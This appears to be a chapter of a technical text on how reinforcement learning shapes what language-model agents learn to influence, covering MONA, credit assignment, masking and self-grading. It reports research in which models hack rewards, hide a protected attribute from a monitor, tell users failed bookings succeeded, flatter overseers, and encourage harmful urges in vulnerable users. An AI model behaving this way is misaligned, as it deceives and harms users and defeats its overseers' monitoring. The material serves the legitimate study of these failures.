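MONA, the method introduced earlier, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It cuts the path to everything after the current step, so the designer doesn't have to list the delicate variables. The agent picks the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still act on long-term plans, but it learns only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

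Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed the method to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

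In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct and valid, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

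In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Its decisions were more accurate than is possible without knowing nationality, and became much worse when the researchers swapped nationalities. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

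The monitor did not cause the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents learned to do this when they optimized over many steps, but not when they optimized over one. With noise added to the overseer's approval, a one-step horizon was often too short to solve the task. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without hacking, but one that was too long brought the hacking back.

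These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual result of a frozen copy of the model making the decision. The agent then learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. It still optimized a single step, but the approval now depended on the outcome, which restored the path that MONA had cut. Approval from a prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward and so raise the approval.

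MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. A model could write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or it could flatter the overseer, since it still has a control incentive over the approval.

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's approval reflects perfect foresight. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and understood how good it was only after the game. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for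 the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring could still catch most reward hacking before it did serious harm.

They also report an inconclusive test. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents found ways to do this, including hiding their price limits in their bids, but never settled on any of them. Ordinary training produced the same competitive bidding as MONA, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

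Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, later tested what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. Heath first checked the published results for neural-network agents. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, it hacked the reward in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm what the original team reported, but they come from that team's released data and not from a new training run.

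Heath then replaced the exact approval with two small classifiers, which estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking, and used the difference as the reward. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations ran only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training could make the agent more useful or bring the hacking back.

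## How language-model training divides the agent from its environment

MONA deliberately limits what a language model can gain by planning ahead. Ordinary training setups also limit this, depending on when an episode ends and how the learning algorithm assigns credit. Their designers seldom describe these choices as limits on influence.

### Training on single replies

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to treat this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward is typically zero until the reply is complete, when a program or another model scores it. The discount factor is usually 1.

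In single-turn training, the episode ends with that reply. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe this as a decision process with only one step, whose only state is the prompt. If we write out where the prompts come from, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,a)\,\big]$$

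Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for a fixed collection of prompts, and $r(x,a)$ for the score of reply $a$ to prompt $x$.

This objective is the same whether we call the whole reply one action or call each token an action. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the two descriptions give the same total reward. The episode ends after one reply either way, and this is what matters for steering.

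Single-turn training is therefore a contextual bandit, like the advertising model described earlier. The next prompt comes from $\mathcal{D}$ regardless of what the model has just written, so later questions and users are exogenous. A reply that leaves someone confused, or dependent on the chatbot, may change what that person asks next, but the next training prompt is unrelated. When a prompt includes a long earlier conversation, the model learns to continue such conversations well but gets no credit for bringing them about.

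The model can still learn to steer the rest of its reply and the score. For example, it can learn to write out its reasoning first if that makes the final answer more likely to be right. If the scorer gives higher scores to confident replies, the model can also learn to sound confident.

### Training on conversations and tool use

A model that works as an agent searches the web, runs programs or talks to a user over many turns. Researchers usually describe this as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) gives an example from a text adventure. The agent writes "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, but it can't see the game's full map.

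In the notation of Ren and colleagues, a run is a trajectory

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the task, $a_t$ is what the model writes on turn $t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is what comes back from a tool or a user. The history $h_t$ contains everything up to and including $o_t$. Tool results, files and the user's later messages are now endogenous, and the agent can have a control incentive over any of them that affects a reward before the episode ends. The choice of task is still exogenous, and so is whatever happens after the episode.

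| Formulation | One action | What the action can affect in the model | What the model treats as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | A token | The rest of the reply and its score | The prompt and all later prompts |
| Single-turn | A whole reply | The score of that reply | The prompt and all later prompts |
| Multi-turn | A whole message or tool call | Later tool results, user messages and scores in the same episode | The task and everything after the episode |

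Some descriptions of the multi-turn process make a narrower assumption about what the agent can control. Zhang, Geng and colleagues divide the agent's output into structured actions, such as tool calls, which can change the environment, and ordinary text, which does not. This is reasonable for a private chain of reasoning, but it is false when text that a user reads affects what they think or write next. The distinction affects training only if a designer builds it into the learning algorithm, because the standard update treats both kinds of output alike.

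### Why environment tokens drop out of the gradient

Most language-model training uses *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the weights in the direction that raises expected reward. To find that direction, we start with the probability of a whole trajectory:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = P(o_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, its gradient is

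$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with a term for the task, one for each of the model's turns and one for each response from the environment. Only the model's turns depend on $\theta$. A database returns the same rows for a given query whatever the model's weights are, so the gradient of that term is zero. The remaining terms split into tokens:

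$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,R(\tau)\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,<i})\Big]$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th token of turn $t$, and $a_{t,<i}$ denotes the tokens before it in that turn. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that only the policy depends on the weights. The environment still affects the average because it helps produce the trajectories being averaged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the transition model strongly affects which trajectories the agent samples.

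In practice, this result leads to *observation masking*. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes a typical implementation. While the agent runs, the program records which tokens come from the model. It later feeds the whole sequence through the model but includes only the tokens the model wrote in the loss. The model can still read the environment's tokens when it chooses its next action.

Without the mask, training would also push the model to predict the environment's text. *Selective Rollout* warns that unexpected text from the environment then causes sudden large gradients. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, adds that the model might memorize the contents of particular databases instead of learning how to inspect any database.

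### Masked tokens can still be steered

Reward can still teach a model to influence text that the mask excludes, because masking only stops training from teaching the model to write those tokens itself.

Suppose a support chatbot earns 1 if the customer answers "thanks" and 0 otherwise. It can send a full explanation, which gets thanks 90% of the time, or a curt one, which gets thanks 20% of the time. Let a single weight $\theta$ set the probability of the full explanation to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for the full explanation and $-p$ for the curt one. At $p = 0.5$, the expected update is

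$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.175$$

It is positive, so the chatbot learns to send full explanations. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the share of customers who write "thanks" rises from 55% to 90%, although the loss does not include that word. The calculation would be the same if the first reply were flattery and the second were an honest correction.

If the program removed the mask and weighted the customer's words by the same reward, only conversations that ended in "thanks" would count. The model would therefore learn to predict "thanks" even after curt replies, although 80% of customers do not thank it for those. It would predict customers' responses less accurately, and its direct incentive to please them would not change.

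Some researchers train models to predict observations, but without weighting them by reward. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, did this during the imitation stage that often comes before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned small models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which the terminal's output made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version to predict only the agent's commands and another to predict the output as well. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, with no loss on observations.

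The two versions performed about equally well before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict output solved 7.2% of tasks on its first attempt on a terminal benchmark, compared with 5.6% for the version trained only on commands. With 8 billion parameters, the output-predicting version did slightly worse on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Training only on commands had left the model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before any fine-tuning.

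Masking can therefore affect how well a model predicts the results of its actions, and so how well it can steer, but it doesn't determine which results earn reward. Prediction doesn't always help. *Model What Matters* (2026) reports that predicting complete observations during reinforcement learning sometimes gives worse results than reinforcement learning alone, and that predicting only the parts that matter for later decisions gives better results.

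A prediction loss trains the model to predict a command's output, but it doesn't reinforce the choice of a command whose output was easy to predict. If a designer instead added predictive accuracy to the reward, the agent could raise its reward by choosing commands with predictable output. Krueger and colleagues' recommender had the same kind of incentive, because it could score better by driving away unpredictable users.

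### Environments that share the model's weights

The derivation assumed that the environment does not depend on $\theta$. This is false if the same model also plays the user, grades the work or writes the tasks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, give the general rule for a score $f$ that may itself depend on the weights:

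$$\nabla \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\,f_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\,\big[\,f_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) + \nabla f_\theta(\tau)\,\big]$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning the final term is zero, because the score of a given trajectory is fixed. If the user simulator and the grader both share the trained weights, the full gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_\theta(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \;+\; R_\theta(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log P_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t) \;+\; \nabla R_\theta(\tau)\Big]$$

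The standard update keeps only the sum over the agent's own actions $a_t$. It masks the simulated user's words and treats the grade as a constant. Designers will often want to leave out the other terms, because the one containing $P_\theta$ would train the simulated user to respond in ways that lead to high grades, and $\nabla R_\theta$ would train the grader to give higher grades.

An update can change the grader even when the gradient leaves out the term for that change. Suppose a model writes a good report half the time, and its grader gives good reports 0.8 and bad ones 0.4. A small increase in a weight that the model and grader share raises the fraction of good reports at a rate of 0.25 and every grade at a rate of 0.3. Better writing then contributes 0.1 to the rate at which the average grade rises (the 0.4 difference between grades × 0.25), and leniency contributes 0.3. The standard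 update uses only the 0.1, but leniency accounts for three quarters of the measured improvement. If the team then keeps whichever version gets the best grades from its own grader, the process as a whole selects partly for leniency.

A real model has billions of weights, so the side effect on the grader depends on how much writing and grading use the same ones. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains one model both to write research reports and to select the criteria for judging them, because the two roles need overlapping abilities. As evaluator, the model earns extra reward for criteria that lead to consistent reports. This gives the evaluator a control incentive over the writer's behaviour, and consistent reports aren't necessarily good ones. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (jianyuh, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek also used the model under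 training as its own grader for tasks that are hard to check automatically.

In self-play, one model plays both sides of a game. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a model this way on two-player games. If training used the full gradient of the first player's reward, it would also teach the model to lose when it plays second. The two players' rewards always add up to zero, so adding their full gradients would cancel them exactly. Self-play works because training uses each side's reward to update only that side's moves and treats the opponent as part of the environment. The opponent still changes with every update, and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, since the opponent improves along with the player.

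The tasks can depend on the weights too. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model writes difficult questions and then answers them, so $P(o_0)$ is no longer a fixed collection of prompts. *SPADE* (2026) reports that two earlier projects, R-Zero and Tool-R0, got better results with separate copies of the model for the two roles than with shared weights. Separate weights remove the extra terms from the answering model's gradient. But if the question writer keeps training on how well the other model answers, those answers still affect later questions.

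*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two goals for a policy whose environment responds to it. A *stable* policy is the best response to the environment it produces. An *optimal* policy gets the most reward when its effect on the environment is included, and it can get more than any stable policy. Repeated training that treats each version of the environment as fixed can settle on a stable policy without optimizing for the best overall one. For a chatbot whose users adapt to it, the optimal policy may be the one that changes its users in the ways that most increase reward.

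### Credit per turn, per trajectory and within a group

Within an episode, what an agent can learn to steer depends on how later rewards count towards earlier turns. Suppose a chatbot can give one of two replies. Reply A scores 1.0 now and leads to a score of 0.2 on the next turn, while reply B scores 0.8 now and leads to 0.9.

| | Score now | Score later | Per-turn credit | Trajectory credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
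| Reply A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Reply B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Reply A is better under per-turn credit, but reply B is better under trajectory credit. With a discount factor, the two replies are equal at $\gamma = 2/7$ (about 0.29), and B is better at higher values.

B may earn its later 0.9 by asking a question that helps the chatbot solve the user's problem, or by persuading the user to distrust every other source, which makes the user easier to please on the next turn. The scores are the same in both cases. Training a chatbot to help over a whole conversation requires giving it credit for later effects, which can also reward manipulation.

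Even when training gives a reward on every turn, an early action can get credit for rewards from later turns. Wang and Ammanabrolu, for example, attach each turn's reward to the token that ends the turn, but their objective adds up the rewards from all turns. They found that frequent rewards speed up training, though how well this works depends on the algorithm.

A common algorithm is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which measures how its reward compares with those of the others:

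$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In multi-turn training, the simplest method gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, based on the trajectory's total reward, as *MARSHAL* (2025) explains. Suppose two of four trajectories start with reply A and total 1.2 each, while the other two start with reply B and total 1.7 each. Subtracting the mean of 1.45 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.25 gives A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1. If the designer compares only the scores of the first reply, A gets +1 and B gets −1.

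The comparison removes whatever the samples share, such as a difficult task or an impatient user, much as Dietterich and colleagues remove an exogenous reward. But dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the difference. If B's total were only 0.01 higher than A's and nothing else varied, the advantages would still be −1 and +1. A tiny effect on users could have as much weight in the update as a large one. In practice, other differences between the samples would usually outweigh such a small effect in any single group.

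GRPO measures later rewards directly. Other algorithms use a *critic*, a second network that estimates the total reward still to come. Ren and colleagues compute an advantage for each turn from the critic's estimates $V$. With rewards on every turn and no discounting, the calculation is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} \lambda^\ell\, \delta_{t+\ell}$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much to rely on rewards that actually arrived later and how much on the critic's forecast. If the critic correctly expects 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B, then B wins at any $\lambda$. If the critic can't distinguish the two situations and expects 0.55 after both, B's lead over A is

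$$-0.2 + 0.7\,\lambda$$

B now wins only if $\lambda$ is above 2/7. For effects that the critic's value estimates do not reflect, $\lambda$ acts like a discount factor, even when the stated discount factor is 1.

Many methods apply $\lambda$ once per token. If $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the next turn has 200 tokens, the later surprise has a weight of $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, and training favors A. Ren and colleagues apply $\lambda$ once per turn, so the weight would be 0.99 and training would favor B. Message length then doesn't affect how far ahead the agent learns to steer.

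They chose this design after studying 2,048 trajectories from one training run of a search agent. In the median trajectory, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates. This suggests that the estimates changed mostly when search results arrived and much less while the model was writing, although one run can't show the same for other agents. The method adjusts the credit of individual tokens within each turn but keeps the turn's average fixed. It improved results on search, tool-use and automation tasks.

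Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods for language models use complete measured returns instead of a critic's forecasts. This makes training more sensitive to long-run effects that nobody thought to represent, as long as those effects change the reward before the episode ends.

Effects on later episodes still get no credit. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a short strategy before acting. It sometimes sees strategies from its earlier attempts at the same task, so that it can avoid their mistakes or build on their successes. On a set of programming problems, this raised its success rate in training to 73%, compared with 64% for the best alternative. An earlier attempt can therefore help a later one succeed, but each receives only its own final reward.

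### Summaries and memory as state abstractions

A long run can produce more text than a model can read efficiently, so some agents act on a summary of the history. Such a summary is a state abstraction. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ideal summary would keep everything in the history that matters for later decisions, but that nobody knows how to compute one.

The agent keeps the task, an estimate of its progress, the actions it has tried at the current stage, the actions available, and selected observations. It learned from successful runs in which another language model had marked the observations needed later. Across eight environments, it completed 81.0% of tasks and averaged 9.5 steps, compared with 13.0 for earlier agents. Under this rule for selecting observations, a remark showing that a user is becoming upset would be worth keeping only if it helped complete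 the task.

Leaving the remark out stops the agent from responding to it, but whether this also stops the agent from learning to upset or flatter users depends on the learning rule, as it did when the news feed had no record of its reader's interest. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, train an agent that sees only its current subtask, the latest observation and a short progress note. They use a form of Q-learning, so if the agent sees the same things after flattery as after honesty, both get the same credit for future reward, even if flattered users later give higher scores.

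The design of Zhen and colleagues also has a short horizon for detailed actions. The part of the agent that carries out a subtask gets a reward of 1 on the step that completes the subtask and 0 otherwise. It gets the same reward for finding an object whether it leaves the room tidy or empties every drawer onto the floor, even if the mess makes the next subtask harder. Another part chooses the subtasks and receives the environment's own reward, so it can learn to avoid subtasks that tend to cause such problems. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, one 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 97.0% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 76.9% for the best earlier method.

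An agent can also steer summaries. In this system, the same weights write the progress note and choose the actions, and training rewards notes that lead to better results. A note is therefore an action that influences the agent's later behaviour. If a separate, fixed model wrote the notes, they would belong to the environment, and the agent could affect them only through what it gave that model to summarize.

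*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes a method that stores an agent's memories in its weights. During a task, the agent writes question-and-answer pairs about what it has learned, and a brief round of training on them adjusts its weights for the rest of the task. The method treats writing these pairs as an action, so the agent can learn which memories are useful. But the gradient calculation treats the resulting adjustment as fixed, so it leaves out how the starting weights affect the change that a given set of pairs produces.

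### Splitting a run into separate calls

*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system for training existing agents with few changes to their code. Earlier methods joined all the turns of a run into one long sequence and masked the parts the model had not written. Agent Lightning instead divides the run into separate calls to the model and records an input, an output and a reward for each.

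An agent that answers questions from a collection of documents might call the model twice. The first call turns the user's question into a search query. A search tool returns some passages, and the second call uses them to write the answer. Each call becomes a separate training example, with the query as the output of the first and the answer as the output of the second. The passages appear only in the second example's input, so the loss excludes them without a mask. The input can also be a summary or a specially assembled prompt, because consecutive calls do not have to form one continuous text.

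Agent Lightning gives every call the final reward of the whole run, so training on examples that look single-turn does not make the agent myopic. If the answer earns 1, the query also gets 1, so the agent can learn to write queries that bring back useful passages. If each call got only its own immediate reward, the query would get 0 whether or not it found anything, and the agent could not learn to steer its search results. The data format would be the same, so a reader could tell the difference only from the credit rule.

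Giving every call in a run equal credit does not distinguish good calls from bad ones. A good query gets a low score if the model then misreads the passages, and this error averages out only over many runs. Luo and colleagues suggest that future versions estimate a value for each call.

They also group the calls by task, so each call is compared with all the calls from every attempt at the same task. Suppose one attempt succeeds in two calls and another fails after six. If each call counts equally, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, whereas averaging over attempts would give 0.5. Under GRPO's formula, each call in the successful attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each call in the failed attempt gets about −0.58, where comparing whole attempts would give +1 and −1. The number of calls in each attempt therefore affects how strongly training reinforces each call.

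Designers can add intermediate rewards based on monitoring data, such as whether a tool call returned an error. These rewards give the agent more frequent feedback, but they also create a control incentive over the monitoring signal. If each successful call earned a small bonus, an agent could collect more reward by making easy, unnecessary calls.

When one model plays several roles, the designer can choose which roles to train by training on only their calls. The other roles then become part of the environment, but training also changes how the model behaves in them because all the roles share weights. For several models with separate weights, Luo and colleagues say the simplest approach is to treat each one as an independent decision process. They acknowledge that this ignores how the models' policies depend on one another, a problem that independent learners also have in games, and suggest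 multi-agent methods as a more principled alternative.

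## What language-model agents learn to influence in users, simulators and graders

The training setup determines which kinds of influence a language model can be rewarded for, but it takes experiments to find out which ones the model learns. Most of these experiments use simulated users, because training needs many thousands of conversations and some of the learned behaviour would harm real people.

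### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the first detailed study of the question, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Each chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot answered the users, another language model rated the replies on the users' behalf, and an algorithm called KTO made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot then produced the conversations for the next round.

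The experiments covered four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a harmful urge and likes encouragement | 1 | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Asks for a booking that fails, but can't see the error | 2 | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
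| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model was almost entirely harmless outside the advice setting. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the episode ends after one reply. The chatbot is rewarded for the user's approval but not for what the user does afterwards, so it learns to steer the rating and harms the user as a side effect. In the advice setting, the reply affects the user's decision, the decision affects how the user feels, and that feeling affects the next rating, so the chatbot has a control incentive over the decision. In this simulation, users who do the harmful thing have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The result shows that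 a chatbot can learn to steer a person's decision when doing so raises its ratings, but not how often it would raise them in reality.

Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. Training at the longer horizons was unstable, so they attribute this result to the optimizer and expect better optimization methods to make manipulation more effective.

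### Targeting a small minority

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users, one that gave sensible ratings and one that approved of harmful encouragement. The second group's background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

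Being a small share of users doesn't protect vulnerable people, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while among vulnerable users the figures are 20% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that is honest with everyone gets approval 78.8% of the time, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users gets 80.2%. A company that watched only the average might not notice such a small change. But in conversations with vulnerable users, encouragement raises approval from 20% to 90%, so training on those conversations strongly reinforces it.

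The chatbot can do this only because the conversation contains clues about who will rate it. Williams and colleagues point out that when a paid annotator judges a reply, the model usually knows nothing about that person, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. As an example of such exploitation, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead evaluators about factual questions and code.

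### Safety data and filters

The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety-training examples into every round. In the therapy setting, this reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It also improved the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the models looked safer than they were. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

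The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation before training and remove those it classified as harmful. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a list of principles, one with a five-point harm scale, and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, yet the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

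In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users still gave low ratings when they heard about an error, so the chatbot still gained by keeping the error from them, and the filter had blocked only the most obvious way to do that.

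Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to write out its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had not included such reasoning. They don't take this as proof of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

### Learning to help over several turns

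Credit for later turns can also make a model more useful. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, start from the problem that a model trained on single replies has little reason to ask what the user wants, because a question looks less helpful than an answer. Their method scores a reply $m$ by simulating how the conversation might continue:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\,R(h, m, f)\,\big], \qquad R = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + J$$

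Here $h$ is the conversation so far, and $f$ is a simulated continuation of at most $w$ turns in which GPT-4o-mini plays the user. $S$ measures task success, $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $J$ is another model's score for how engaging the conversation is.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The assistant can guess the details and write the program (reply A) or ask about them first (reply B). A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A. Both replies score zero on immediate task success, since A's program is wrong and B contains no program. When the score includes two or three further turns, B scores clearly higher, because the user's answers lead to a correct program.

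The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version Wu and colleagues trained with their best-performing method overall.

| Measure (0–100) | Original | With prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
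| Interactivity when editing documents | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |

The increase in interactivity is the weakest evidence here, because the training reward already included a model's score for engagement. A more convincing study had 201 people each write a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

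Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. It learned to get information from users more reliably than it learned when to ask for it. The study covered single sessions, so it could not show whether people came to rely on the assistant.

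### Simulators that reward the wrong skill

An agent can learn to exploit mistakes in a simulator's model of how people respond. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with an agent's errors, so the agent can learn to win their approval without completing the task. Suppose checking a customer's records solves 80% of problems and a confident guess solves 50%. If the simulated customer approves every correct solution and most wrong guesses, guessing might earn approval 95% of the time. Training would favour guessing, and the share of real problems solved would fall from 80% to 50%.

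*LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two simulated users based on the same model, one set to give nearly the same wording every time and one set to vary it. Agents trained with the predictable user earned rising rewards but got worse at the task, apparently because they had learned phrases that drew out hints or favourable answers. The paper calls this "user-simulator hacking". Agents trained with the varied user did not get worse in this way.

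The best evidence on whether training with simulated users transfers to real people comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They treat the user as the transition function, which determines what the assistant sees after each reply. They used the same starting 3-billion-parameter assistant, judges and learning algorithm throughout, and changed only the simulator. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in real chatbot conversations.

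The first three rows of the table show the judges' scores out of 100. The last row shows how often people preferred a trained assistant to the original.

| Tested with | Original | Trained with role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second fine-tuned simulator, new to both | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
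| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. The assistant trained on more realistic users did well with every simulator and with people. When tested with a fine-tuned simulator, its lead over an assistant trained with role-play grew as conversations went on. The 283 participants all did writing tasks, and the assistants were small, so the size of the effect may differ with other tasks or larger assistants.

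Training with a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a significantly better assistant, but training with a larger role-playing model did not. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant beat the original 68% of the time when its fine-tuned simulator had 7 or 14 billion parameters and 75% of the time when it had 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like the people it imitates.

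A role-playing simulator can still be good enough. Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing model as their simulator, and people preferred their assistant. But their reward included success at a defined task, and they used different models, so we can't tell from these two studies why one transferred better.

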